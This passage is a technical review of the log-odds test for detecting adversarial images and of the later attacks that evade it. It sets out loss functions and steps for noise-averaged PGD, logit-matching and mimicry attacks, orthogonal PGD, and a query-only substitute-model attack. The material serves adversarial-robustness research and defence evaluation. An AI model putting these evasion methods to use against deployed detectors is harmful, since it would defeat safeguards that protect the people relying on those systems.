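### Results against attacks that ignore the test

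The figures below were claimed in 2019 for attackers who did not account for the test. Both Tramèr and colleagues and *Are Odds Really Odd?* later evaded the test almost completely with attacks designed to defeat it.

Roth and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks against 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The largest was a wide ResNet, a deep network with many channels in each layer, and the others were plain convolutional networks with seven and four layers. Each cell of the table gives the figure for clean images first, then the figure for attacked ones. The corrected accuracies come from the logistic models.

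| Network | Accuracy without defence | Share flagged | Accuracy after correction | Accuracy with adversarial training instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 96.2% / 2.6% | 0.2% / 99.1% | 96.0% / 92.7% | 87.3% / 55.2% |
| Seven layers | 93.8% / 3.9% | 0.8% / 95.0% | 93.6% / 89.5% | 82.2% / 44.4% |
| Four layers | 73.5% / 14.5% | 1.4% / 93.8% | 71.0% / 67.6% | 68.2% / 40.4% |

On the wide ResNet, the test missed fewer than 1% of PGD inputs, and the correction restored accuracy to within 3.5 points of its original level on clean images. On the four-layer network, a false positive rate of 1.4% can't account for the 2.5-point drop in clean accuracy if only flagged inputs receive a new label, so the two results may come from different samples or thresholds.

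On ImageNet, Roth and colleagues tested five pretrained networks against PGD with a budget of 2/255, which lowered accuracy from 69–77% to 5.7–7.2%. The test detected 99.6–99.9% of the attacked images, with false positive rates of 0.3–1.9%. Roth and colleagues remark that detection seems to improve as networks become more complex. This holds for the three CIFAR-10 networks but not for ImageNet, where the older VGG networks had the highest detection rates and the lowest false positive rates, and Inception V3 did worst on both measures.

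The false positive rates differ more than the detection rates and matter more in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, the detector would raise about 99 correct alarms and 20 false ones for the wide ResNet, and about 100 correct alarms and 188 false ones for Inception V3.

Detection and corrected accuracy were nearly constant from 10 to 1,000 PGD steps. Roth and colleagues also weakened finished perturbations by keeping each entry with probability q and setting the rest to zero. As the perturbations grew stronger, the classifier made more errors, but the detection rate rose fast enough to make up for them.

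Roth and colleagues then tried two attacks that they had not used to train the logistic models. They used the seven-layer network and thresholds that allowed up to 5% false positives. PGD with a limit on L2 length reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 4.8%, but it was no more effective against the defense than the original attack. The test detected 96.1% of the PGD examples at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and the correction restored accuracy to 92.9%.

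The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack was more successful. The test detected 91.6% of the images it produced, but also flagged 4.8% of clean images. Accuracy after correction was 77.9% on attacked images and 89.7% on clean ones. More than a fifth of attacked images thus ended up with a wrong label, about twice the share for the PGD attack that had supplied the training data. Roth and colleagues call the change in performance slight, which is fair for L2 PGD but not for Carlini-Wagner.

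They also compared these results with feature squeezing, a detector by Xu, Evans and Qi that compares the classifier's predictions on an input and on a simplified version of it. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected every Carlini-Wagner input at a false positive rate below 5%, and its corrected accuracy on attacked images was 83%, somewhat better than the log-odds test. Against L-infinity PGD it detected only 55%, 44 points less than the log-odds test. The two sets of figures come from different networks, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

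The comparison with adversarial training, in the last column of the table, is harder to interpret because the two defences faced attackers with different knowledge. The log-odds test did better by more than 37 points on the wide ResNet under attack and by almost nine on clean images, but the PGD attack did not account for the test. An adversarially trained network has no separate detector, so PGD follows the gradients of the complete defence. When Roth and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the noise, the log-odds test's detection rate on the wide ResNet fell to 71.4%.

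### A second implementation

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin, van Dijk and colleagues (2020) wrote their own version of the test, using the released code as a guide. In their version, false alarms lowered accuracy on clean images far more. Accuracy fell by 21 points on CIFAR-10, from 92.8% to about 71%, and by 18 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

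The weaker attack they used for calibration may explain part of the difference. Like Roth and colleagues, they used 256 noise draws per image and set the thresholds using PGD inputs. But they limited the PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is little more than one pixel level, compared with eight in the original experiments. Perturbations this weak are harder to detect, so a threshold low enough to catch them also flags many clean images.

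Mahmood and colleagues report how the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 version on clean images changes with the threshold, but the false positive rates they state are puzzling. Accuracy rises from 0.3% at a stated rate of 1% to 86.2% at 50% and 99.3% at 80%, whereas more false positives should lower it. The figures would make sense if the stated rate were the share of adversarial inputs that the test misses. In that case, the test would have rejected nearly all clean images when set to catch 99% of these weak attacks, and about one in seven even when set to catch only half.

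In return for this loss, the test gave moderate protection against black-box attackers. Mahmood and colleagues trained a substitute network on the labels that the defended system returned, attacked the substitute with several standard methods, and submitted the resulting images to the defended system. When the attacker had all the training data, the attack that worked best on an undefended network left it with 25.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the log-odds test raised this by 31.9 points. Averaged over attackers with between 1% and 100% of the data, the gain was 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

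Mahmood and colleagues suggest that part of the gain comes from leaving the attacker with less training data. A flagged query returns no class label, so the attacker can't use it to train the substitute model. They add that this helps only if the test is accurate and does not reject too many clean inputs, a condition their own version hardly met.

### A small network in place of thresholds

The log-odds test uses only changes in the logits, not the logits themselves. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran used both. They fed the ten logits of the original image and the ten average logits of its noisy copies to a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The network learned to separate clean images from attacked ones instead of applying a fixed formula. Hosseini and colleagues note that such a network can reproduce the log-odds test exactly, so with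 enough training it should do at least as well.

They trained on 800 CIFAR-10 images and an attacked version of each, validated on another 200 images, and compared the two detectors on 1,000 test images. The classifier under attack was a ResNet-56, a 56-layer network with 92.7% accuracy. The attack was targeted PGD with 50 steps, a budget of 8/255 and the Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 50, which favours high-confidence errors.

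They used only Gaussian noise, drew 256 samples per image at each of four magnitudes, and clipped the noisy images to the valid pixel range. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. The first column gives the standard deviation of the noise on their scale, where pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the second gives it in pixel levels.

| Noise | In pixel levels | Log-odds test | Small network |
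|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 38.2% | 97.8% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 128 | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 1,275 | 96.9% | 98.1% |

The small network did better at every magnitude, but the difference was large only for the weakest noise. There, the log-odds test reached just 55.4% even with 5% false positives allowed, while the small network reached 99.4%. Noise of about one pixel level barely moves the logits, so the log-odds test has little to measure. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the small network's advantage to anomalies in the logits other than a drift towards the true class. One such anomaly may be the size of the original logits, since an attack that aims for a lead of 50 is likely to produce unusual values even before the defender adds noise.

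Like the logistic models for correction, the small network has the weakness of learning from a particular attack. The detection rates in the table are for new images but the same attack used in training, so they are little evidence of how well the network would recognise other attacks.

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that the log-odds test relies on small movements around an input. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10, clipping sets more than nine in ten pixel values to the minimum or maximum, almost regardless of the original image. The noisy copies retain hardly any trace of the image or the attacker's perturbation, yet the test still detected 96.9% of the attacked images.

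## What the log-odds test measures

Roth and colleagues take a large log-odds shift as a sign that an input is fragile under noise. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that an unusually confident prediction can produce one too. They split the shift for a class i into two parts:

log-odds shift = s₁ + s₂

s₁ = z̄ᵢ − z̄_y

s₂ = z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)

Here s₁ is the log-odds of class i averaged over the noisy copies, and s₂ is the lead of the predicted class y over class i without noise. s₁ is negative as long as y stays ahead of class i on average over the noisy copies.

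The table shows three inputs with invented numbers. The clean input has the same values as the dog photograph in the earlier example.

| Input | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average log-odds under noise (s₁) | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD input deep inside the wrong class | 20 | −12 | 8 |
| Adversarial input just past the boundary | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Clean input | 5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |

With the raw threshold of 2.24 from that example, the test flags both adversarial inputs, but for different reasons. Noise overturns the prediction for the input just past the boundary, and the true class then leads by 3 on average. The PGD input keeps its wrong label under noise, but its average lead falls from 20 to 12, the largest shift of the three inputs. Its remaining lead is still far larger than the clean input's 4.5, so "fragile" is an odd word for it. A majority vote would probably correct the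 boundary input but accept the PGD input's wrong label.

PGD tends to produce a large s₂ because it optimises for a large lead. The original Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops where s₂ is close to zero. Tramèr and colleagues expect a large s₁ there, since inputs near the boundary are rarely stable, but being near the boundary is not enough to make s₁ large. At a flat boundary, an input with a lead of 0.1 would have an s₁ of −0.1 and a shift of zero. For s₁ to reach 3, the true class must surround the input on most sides, as He and colleagues found for Carlini-Wagner inputs.

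A large lead doesn't produce a shift by itself either. If noise leaves the lead unchanged, s₁ equals −s₂ and the shift is zero. If noise removes a fixed fraction of the lead, the shift is proportional to the lead. For example, if noise removes a tenth, an input with a lead of 5 has a shift of 0.5, and an input with a lead of 50 has a shift of 5.

### Confidence without noise

Probabilities hide most of this excess confidence. Against a single rival class, a logit lead of 5 gives the predicted class a probability of 99.3%, and a lead of 20 gives it 99.9999998%. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) followed 1,000 adversarial inputs through 100 steps of two attacks on an ImageNet network. The target class's probability reached practically 100% after a few steps, but its logit kept rising.

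They used this for a detector that needs no noise at all. For each class, it sets a limit on the logit of the predicted class:

limit = Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of that logit among correctly classified training images. On CIFAR-10, no clean image exceeded the limit with k = 4.9. The limit averaged 32% of the highest logit that the attacks reached on CIFAR-10, and 21% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The remaining 68% and 79% are shares of a range of logit values, so they are little help in estimating how many inputs from an ordinary attack would exceed the limit. Ozbulak and colleagues nevertheless present them as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected.

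The experiment shows that some attacks leave a trace in s₂ that a defender can find without measuring stability. An attacker can easily remove this trace by adding a limit on the logit to the attack, as Ozbulak and colleagues concede. They propose the detector only as a first check that needs little computation.

### Curvature around the input

A Taylor expansion gives another description of the same shift. Let F(x) = zᵢ(x) − z_y(x) be the log-odds of class i. For small noise η,

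F(x + η) − F(x) ≈ ∇F · η + ½ ηᵀHη

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. If the noise has a mean of zero, the gradient term averages out. If every pixel value also receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, only the diagonal of H matters, and

average shift ≈ (σ²/2) · ∇²F

Here ∇²F is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of F along the pixel directions. If the logits are linear, the Laplacian is zero, and so is the expected shift at any noise level. For other smooth logits, the test measures how the log-odds curves around the input. The shift is positive if random steps move the log-odds towards class i on average.

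The curvature in any one direction can be tiny. With σ = 0.01, a shift of 3 requires a Laplacian of 60,000, or a second derivative of about 20 for each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing a single value by 0.01 would then raise the log-odds by only 0.001 through curvature. Noise changes all the values at once, and the small effects add up to 3. When a single value changes, the gradient affects the log-odds much more than the curvature does, but its effect changes sign when the noise does, so averaging over many draws removes most of it. Using every draw η together with −η would remove it exactly.

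The Laplacian also depends on how steeply the log-odds changes, which connects this description with s₂. Doubling every logit doubles the leads, the Laplacian and the shift, but doesn't move the decision boundary. A high score can therefore come from a sharply curved boundary or from steep logits around a gently curved one.

Direct measurements of the boundary fit this account fairly well. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) found that the boundary is flat in most directions near data points. Two years before the log-odds test, the paper used an asymmetry in the remaining curvature to tell original images from slightly perturbed ones and to recover the labels.

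In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of decision boundaries around 50 CIFAR-10 test images. The boundary was more curved between an image and a nearby adversarial point than between two test images. Near the images, the boundary of a normally trained network tended to have negative mean curvature. Under their definition, this means that small sideways steps from the boundary lead back towards the true class on average, which would contribute to a positive log-odds shift. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, so the test might measure a smaller shift on an adversarially trained network.

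These measurements concern points on the boundary itself. PGD inputs can lie well beyond it, where the curvature of the log-odds may be different.

### Kinks and clipped pixels

The Laplacian formula requires smooth logits, but many image classifiers don't have them because their hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The log-odds then consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. Its second derivatives are zero inside each piece and undefined at the kinks, so the formula predicts a shift of zero at almost every input. This is right only if the noise is too weak to cross a kink. Paiton and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU, a smoother function, so that they could measure curvature.

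For a single ReLU unit, the effect of Gaussian noise has an exact formula. If the unit receives the value a, and noise gives this value a standard deviation of b, then

average output = a · Φ(a/b) + b · φ(a/b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) uses this result for networks with one hidden layer. At the kink, where a = 0, noise raises the average output by 0.40b. One standard deviation away the rise is 0.083b, and three standard deviations away it is 0.0004b.

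In such a network, the shift comes almost entirely from units that the noise can switch on or off. Each unit's contribution depends on how much more it raises the logit for class i than the logit for class y. If there are many kinks, spread evenly around the input, their total effect grows with σ², as it does for smooth logits. For Gaussian noise, the curvature formula becomes exact if the Laplacian of F is replaced by the Laplacian of F after Gaussian smoothing, averaged over all noise variances from zero to σ². The shift can therefore still be described in terms of curvature, provided this means curvature at the scale of the noise.

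A defender could in principle estimate s₁ from formulas like these instead of running the classifier on 256 noisy copies. *Network Moments* (Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) derives the mean and variance for a small ReLU network and extends the results to deeper networks by linearising parts of them. Linearisation is risky here because a fully linearised network has no shift. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) instead treats each layer's output as Gaussian, with the correct mean and variance for that layer's input.

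Clipping can also shift the log-odds, even for a linear classifier. *Are Odds Really Odd?* clips noisy images to the valid range of pixel values, so noise can only brighten a black pixel. With σ = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raises a fully black value by 0.004 on average, which is about one level in an 8-bit image. The noise no longer has a mean of zero, so the gradient term no longer averages out. Calibration removes the typical effect for each pair of classes, but the effect may be different for a photograph with large black or overexposed areas.

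With very strong noise, clipping probably reduces the test to a check of the classifier's confidence. This would explain why the test still detected 96.9% of attacked images when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 on a scale from −1 to 1. The noisy copies retain almost nothing of the input, so s₁ must be nearly the same for all inputs with the same predicted class. The shift is then s₂ plus a constant. The attack's target was a lead of 50 logits, so a threshold on s₂ alone could well have detected the attacked images.

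### PGD averaged over noise

Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the noise. At each step of PGD, this attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, using the same noise source as the detector. The detector's thresholds allowed up to 5% false positives.

| Network | Clean inputs flagged | Attacked inputs flagged | Accuracy after correction, clean | Accuracy after correction, attacked |
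|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 4.5% | 71.4% | 91.7% | 56.0% |
| Seven layers | 2.8% | 75.5% | 91.2% | 56.6% |
| Four layers | 4.1% | 81.3% | 69.0% | 56.5% |

Roth and colleagues call these rates remarkably high compared with the undefended networks, whose accuracy under the same attack was between 2.8% and 14.5%. They claim in their introduction that even an attacker aware of the defence cannot evade the detector, but on the wide ResNet more than a quarter of the attacked images did, even though the detector was now flagging 4.5% of clean images instead of 0.2%. The corrected accuracy of 56.0% is barely above the 55.2% that adversarial training achieved on the same architecture, whereas the log-odds test had led by more than 37 points when the attacker ignored it.

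The attack degraded label correction even more than detection. On the wide ResNet, 44% of attacked images received a wrong label, although only 28.6% escaped detection. If both figures come from the same images, the detector flagged at least 15% of the attacked images and then gave them another wrong label. The logistic models, trained on ordinary PGD inputs, did not generalize well to these images.

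Even so, this attack tested the defence poorly because it optimised the wrong quantity. Once the classifier confidently predicts a wrong class, the cross-entropy loss of the true class nearly equals the wrong class's lead over it. Ordinary untargeted PGD therefore maximises s₂, with the true class as class i. PGD on the loss averaged over noisy copies maximises the average lead under noise, which is −s₁. Neither version keeps s₁ + s₂ small, which an attacker must do to evade the test.

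Suppose two adversarial inputs are available to the averaged attack. The first has s₂ = 22 and s₁ = −18, and the second has s₂ = 5 and s₁ = −4.5. The attack selects the first because its average lead under noise is 18, compared with 4.5 for the second. But the first has a shift of 4, so the test flags it, while the second has a shift of 0.5 and would pass. More steps or more noise draws would not help, since a perfect optimiser would also select the first. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss like this inconsistent, meaning that a higher loss does not imply a stronger attack.

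Averaging still lowered the detection rate, probably because an input that keeps a large lead across many noisy copies tends to lose less of that lead. This is a side effect, and the attack need not produce it once it can lower s₁ further in some other way.

Roth and colleagues compared their 71.4% detection rate with the 2% to which Carlini and Wagner had reduced an older detector, which switches off random parts of the network. Making every random version of that network very confident in the wrong class also makes the predictions agree, which helps an attacker evade the older detector. But the same increase in confidence can raise the score in the log-odds test. The difference between the two rates may therefore reflect how well the attack suited each detector more than which detector is sounder.

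They also tried backpropagating through the test itself, which is closer to the right objective, but report that averaging worked better, without explaining why. The test takes a maximum over classes and a majority vote over noise sources, and both can make gradients hard to use. If the optimisation failed for these reasons, its failure is weak evidence that no adversarial inputs pass the test, and logit matching later found some that do.

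### The same idea at four noise levels

Hosseini and colleagues repeated the noise-averaged attack with a loss that gave a weight of 0.25 to the image without noise and 0.75 to the average over ten noisy copies. They kept the rest of the set-up, including κ = 50, the same as in their other experiments. The table gives the detection rates of the log-odds test, with noise on the scale from −1 to 1.

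| Noise | Ordinary attack, 1% false positives | Noise-averaged attack, 1% false positives | Noise-averaged attack, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 3.6% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 77.6% | 88.2% |

At a noise level of 0.1, averaging came close to defeating the test, which detected 3.6% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 1%. But the attacked images still scored differently from clean ones. When Hosseini and colleagues allowed 5% false positives, the detection rate rose to 48.8%. The attack had moved the scores of about 45% of the attacked images to just below the stricter threshold but above the looser one, compared with 4% of clean images in that range.

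The limit of κ = 50 may explain why averaging worked so well there. The loss stops improving once the target class leads by 50, with or without noise. If the attack reaches this limit on both the image and its noisy copies, s₂ is about 50, s₁ is about −50, and the shift is close to zero. Under stronger noise, the image may reach the limit while the copies never do, which leaves a large shift. The cross-entropy loss that Roth and colleagues would have used for untargeted PGD has no such limit.

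At a noise level of 10, averaging could hardly have made the wrong label more stable, because the noisy copies barely depend on the image. The drop from 96.9% to 77.6% may have occurred only because the attack optimized less for the noise-free image, which contributed just a quarter of the loss.

The small network that Hosseini and colleagues trained on the logits was harder to evade in this way. At 1% false positives, it detected between 69.8% and 99.2% of the inputs from the noise-averaged attack, including 74.9% at the level where the log-odds test detected 3.6%. The network also uses the logits themselves, so a lead of 50 would stand out even if noise did not reduce it.

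Tramèr and colleagues conclude that averaging over a defence's randomness is not enough if the attack's objective doesn't suit the defence. For the log-odds test, they want adversarial inputs that are at least as stable under noise as an average clean input and no more confidently classified. The test itself requires only that s₁ + s₂ be small. An input with s₂ = 20 and s₁ = −19.5 would pass because it has the same shift as the clean dog photograph. A limit on the logits or a trained detector might still flag it, so an attacker has good reason to match clean inputs in both s₁ and s₂.

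## Adversarial inputs that imitate clean logits

Within about a year of the log-odds test, two teams independently found how to make adversarial inputs that match clean ones in confidence and stability under noise. They set PGD's target to logits copied from clean images, instead of using it to push the classifier as far into the wrong class as the perturbation budget allows.

Roth and colleagues' original argument for the test was that noise partly undoes an adversarial perturbation if the perturbation is not robust to that noise. The new attacks search for perturbations that are robust to it.

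### Matching a single clean image

Tramèr and colleagues choose a target class t, pick a clean image xₜ of that class and record its logits. They then take an image x of another class and use PGD to find an altered image x′, within the budget, that minimises

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of logits, ten differences on CIFAR-10. It needs no separate term for fooling the classifier because the prediction depends only on the logits. If x′ has nearly the same logits as a clearly recognised photograph of a dog, the classifier labels it a dog. Tramèr and colleagues took the idea from a 2016 attack by Sabour and colleagues, which matches the network's internal representation of another image.

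Tramèr and colleagues ran the logit-matching attack on CIFAR-10, using the test's released code, a wide ResNet and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The test detected 17% of the altered images with one noise source and 10% with ten, although using ten takes far more computation. They link the difference to the thresholds, which the defender has to reset when combining sources to keep the false positive rate fixed.

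This version of the attack does not model the noise. Roth and colleagues averaged their own attack over 100 noisy copies at every step, and the test still detected 71.4% of the resulting adversarial examples. The choice of loss evidently mattered more than modelling the defender's noise.

Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching loss over noise as well. The attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 0%. Since that is below the false positive rate, the test now flagged clean images more often than adversarial ones.

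### Why one target controls confidence and stability

The squared distance limits how far any lead can differ from the clean image's lead. For any two classes y and i,

| (z_y − zᵢ)(x′) − (z_y − zᵢ)(xₜ) | ≤ √2 · ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖

If the squared distance is 0.5, for example, every lead is within 1 of its value for the clean image. The squared distance also penalizes a lead that is too large, whereas cross-entropy decreases as the lead grows. If the clean image has a lead of 5 and the altered one has a lead of 20, the squared distance is at least 15²/2 = 112.5, however well the other logits match.

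Matching without noise fixes only s₂, the noise-free lead, and leaves s₁, the average log-odds under noise, free to vary. In the earlier example, the altered cat photograph had the same log-odds as the clean dog photograph, but its shift was 3.0 and the dog's was 0.5. The loss therefore did not guarantee that the simple version would evade detection, although it already did so 83% of the time. This is probably because the attack avoids the two behaviors that make standard attacks detectable, which are building up an excessive lead that noise then reduces and stopping just past the decision boundary.

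Averaging over noise makes stability part of the objective. Writing z̄ for the average logits of the noisy copies, the averaged loss splits into two parts:

E‖z(x′ + η) − z(xₜ)‖² = ‖z̄ − z(xₜ)‖² + E‖z(x′ + η) − z̄‖²

The first part pulls the average logits under noise towards the clean image's logits, which controls s₁. The second penalises variation among the noisy copies. The log-odds test doesn't measure that variation, so the attack optimises for more stability than the test requires.

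The noise-free logits and the average logits under noise now have the same target. If the first end up within distance a of it and the second within distance b, no log-odds shift can exceed √2 · (a + b). If both matched the target perfectly, every shift would be zero, whereas noise shifts the log-odds of most clean images a little. This is probably why the detection rate fell below the false positive rate.

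In the earlier invented example, the attacker could aim for the dog photograph's logits of 8.0 for dog and 3.0 for cat. Suppose the altered cat photograph has logits of 7.9 for dog and 3.1 for cat, which average 7.6 and 3.4 under noise. The log-odds of cat rises from −4.8 to −4.2, a shift of 0.6. The standardised score is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.25, far below the threshold of 2.3.

### The logit mimicry attack

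*Are Odds Really Odd?*, by Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, aims for the average of a whole class instead of one image. The attacker first sorts validation images by predicted class and computes two logit profiles for each class y:

h_y = average of z(x) over clean images with predicted class y

h′_y = average of z(x + η) over the same images and many noise draws

On CIFAR-10 each profile consists of ten numbers. The attack then changes an image to bring its logits close to the profiles of the target class t:

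loss = α · ‖z(x′) − hₜ‖ + (1 − α) · ‖z(x′ + η) − h′ₜ‖

Hosseini and colleagues set α to 0.25, so the noisy term has three times the weight of the noise-free one. Because the distances are not squared, this ratio holds however far each term is from its target. Unlike the averaged attack by Tramèr and colleagues, Hosseini's attack uses a separate target for noisy inputs, so it imitates the small shift that noise causes in clean images.

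The experiment used the same ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 images and budget of 8/255 as the comparison of the log-odds test with the small neural network. The small network was trained on ordinary Carlini-Wagner inputs. More than 99% of the attacks fooled the classifier. The table gives the detection rates, with noise on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Noise | Log-odds test, 1% false positives | Log-odds test, 5% | Small network, 1% | Small network, 5% |
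|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The test flags at most 2.2% of the images altered by the mimicry attack, less than half the rate at which it flags clean images. Clean images scatter around their class average, and the test flags the outliers. The attack pulls every altered image towards that average, so fewer of them are outliers.

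At the strongest noise and a 1% false positive rate, mimicry lowered the detection rate to zero, while averaging had lowered it only to 77.6%. This fits the explanation that, at this noise level, the test mostly checks the noise-free lead, which mimicry sets to a typical value.

Hosseini and colleagues also found that the true class was not the most likely one for mimicry inputs at any noise level, unlike for Carlini-Wagner inputs. Label correction depends on noise moving the prediction toward the true class, and that drift was also absent.

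They use this to argue that some defences rely on "subtle" properties, which a classifier doesn't need in order to classify well. A particular response of the logits to noise is such a property, because training never required wrong predictions to be fragile. An attacker can therefore imitate it without giving up the misclassification. This is a reason to try mimicry against a new detector, but experiments are needed to show whether it succeeds within a given budget.

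### Training the detector on mimicry inputs

The small network may have missed mimicry inputs because it was trained on the wrong examples. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by training a new detector of the same design on mimicry inputs, with noise at 0.1. At 5% false positives, it caught 62.7% of them, up from 1.6%, so inputs that imitate the class average still differ detectably from clean ones. The difference may be their lack of scatter, since a trained network can learn to flag inputs that are too close to the average, whereas the log-odds test flags only large shifts.

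They then attacked the new detector directly. The attacker adds a term for the probability p that the detector gives to "clean":

loss = 0.25 · (mimicry loss) + 0.75 · (−log p)

The detector is a small differentiable network whose inputs are differentiable functions of the image, so PGD can follow the gradient through the whole system. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 1.7%.

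In the last experiment, Hosseini and colleagues repeated this exchange 25 times. In each round, they generated 1,000 inputs that targeted the current detector, then trained the detector for five epochs on those inputs and 1,000 clean ones. After the last round, they attacked the resulting detector.

| Detector trained on | Mimicry attack, 1% false positives | Mimicry attack, 5% | Attack on this detector, 1% | Attack on this detector, 5% |
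|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry inputs | 26.6% | 62.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds of targeted inputs | 49.4% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

Retraining raised the detection rate by 20 points for plain mimicry but by only about one point for targeted attacks. A defender who tested only against plain mimicry would have missed how little retraining helped against targeted attacks.

### What the retraining results say about logits

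Hosseini and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than their figures support. They say that attackers can always find new inputs that evade both the classifier and any detector, and that the logits of clean and adversarial inputs are not fundamentally distinguishable.

Suppose a detector bases its decision only on the ten noise-free logits and the ten averages under noise. Let P be the distribution of these twenty numbers for clean images and Q their distribution for adversarial ones. Whatever rule the detector uses,

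detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV(P, Q)

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of values. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A detection rate of 83.1% at 5% false positives means that the distance for plain mimicry inputs is at least about 0.78. Their logits are therefore quite different from clean ones, but the original detectors missed the difference.

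A detection rate of 2.9% shows only that one fixed detector misses the inputs made to evade it. Another detector trained on those same inputs might catch many of them. Hosseini and colleagues do not report how well the detector recognised each batch after training on it, so we can't tell whether the trace was disappearing or only changing.

This distinction is of limited help to a defender, because an attacker who knows which detector has been deployed can then adapt to it. The retraining experiment follows this order of events, and the attacker won in every case the paper reports. So while unusual logits are good evidence that someone used a known attack, ordinary logits are very weak evidence that there was no attack.

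If an attack made P and Q equal, no detector restricted to these twenty numbers could have a detection rate above its false positive rate. Matching individual clean images is a more promising way to achieve this than matching class averages, because the targets then have the natural scatter of clean images. Tramèr and colleagues did not train a detector on their adversarial inputs, so it is unclear how close they came to making P and Q equal. An attack can adjust 3,072 values in an image to match only twenty numbers, so a close match is plausible, but there may not be one within eight pixel levels.

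Both teams used residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the retraining experiment used one classifier, one noise level and a detector with two layers of 100 units. A smaller perturbation budget would restrict which logits an attacker can reach. A different kind of training might also do so, and Tramèr and colleagues expect this for adversarially trained classifiers. With a thousand classes, an attacker would have to match a thousand logits, though larger photographs would also provide more pixels to change. A few successful attacks on CIFAR-10 can refute the claim that the log-odds test is secure there, but they can't establish that every detector fails on every network.

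Wider evidence comes from *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, in which Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked four published detectors, three on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Some of these detectors use much more than logits. One, for example, learns from the activations of the network's dense layers. In every case, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector did worse than chance at ranking adversarial inputs against clean ones.

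Their paper also explains why a failed attack on a trained detector proves little. The usual method minimises a weighted sum,

classifier loss + λ · detector score

and a poor choice of λ wastes the budget. The image may look perfectly clean to the detector but keep its correct label, or the reverse. Sometimes no single λ works from the first step to the last. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore work on one goal at a time. While the classifier has not yet output the target class, they follow its gradient, and once it has, they follow the detector's. They also remove from each step the component along the other gradient, so that progress on one goal doesn't undo the other. Against one detector, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, this succeeded every time at the same perturbation size.

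Hosseini and colleagues needed only a fixed weighted sum. Mimicry had already brought the logits near the clean range, so fooling the classifier probably conflicted less than usual with fooling the detector.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, by contrast, claims that retraining can work. It describes a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it, much as in the 25 rounds above. It reports more resilient detectors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This is a reason to doubt that retraining must always fail, but the attacks came from the detector's developers, and the log-odds test also looked strong when only its developers had attacked it.

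Logit matching does not defeat every detector. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used it against a detector that looks for traces of PGD in the network's response to an image. The logit-matching loss violates one of the conditions behind the detector, yet the paper reports that the detector remained effective. The paper estimates that a direct attack through the detector would have taken more than four hours per CIFAR-10 image. That running time may deter some attackers, but it also discourages people from testing the defence.

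### Attackers who can only send queries

The simplest form of logit matching is feasible even if real attackers rarely have full access to the classifier and detector. It requires the classifier's gradients and one clean image of the target class, but not the noise distribution or the thresholds. A gray-box attacker who only suspects that a detector examines the logits could use it, so keeping the detector secret offers little protection if the classifier is public.

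Mahmood and colleagues tested an attack in which the classifier is secret too. The attacker sends images to the defended system and receives a class label or a flag, but no scores. The attack builds a substitute model in five steps.

1. Send the available training images to the system and record the labels, ignoring the original ones. Discard every image that the system flags.
2. Train a substitute network on the remaining images and labels.
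3. Make a new version of each image by moving every pixel value by 0.1, on a scale of length 1, in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's gradient for the recorded label.
4. Add the new images to the old ones and repeat the process, for four rounds of training in all.
5. Attack the finished substitute with standard white-box methods and submit the results to the real system.

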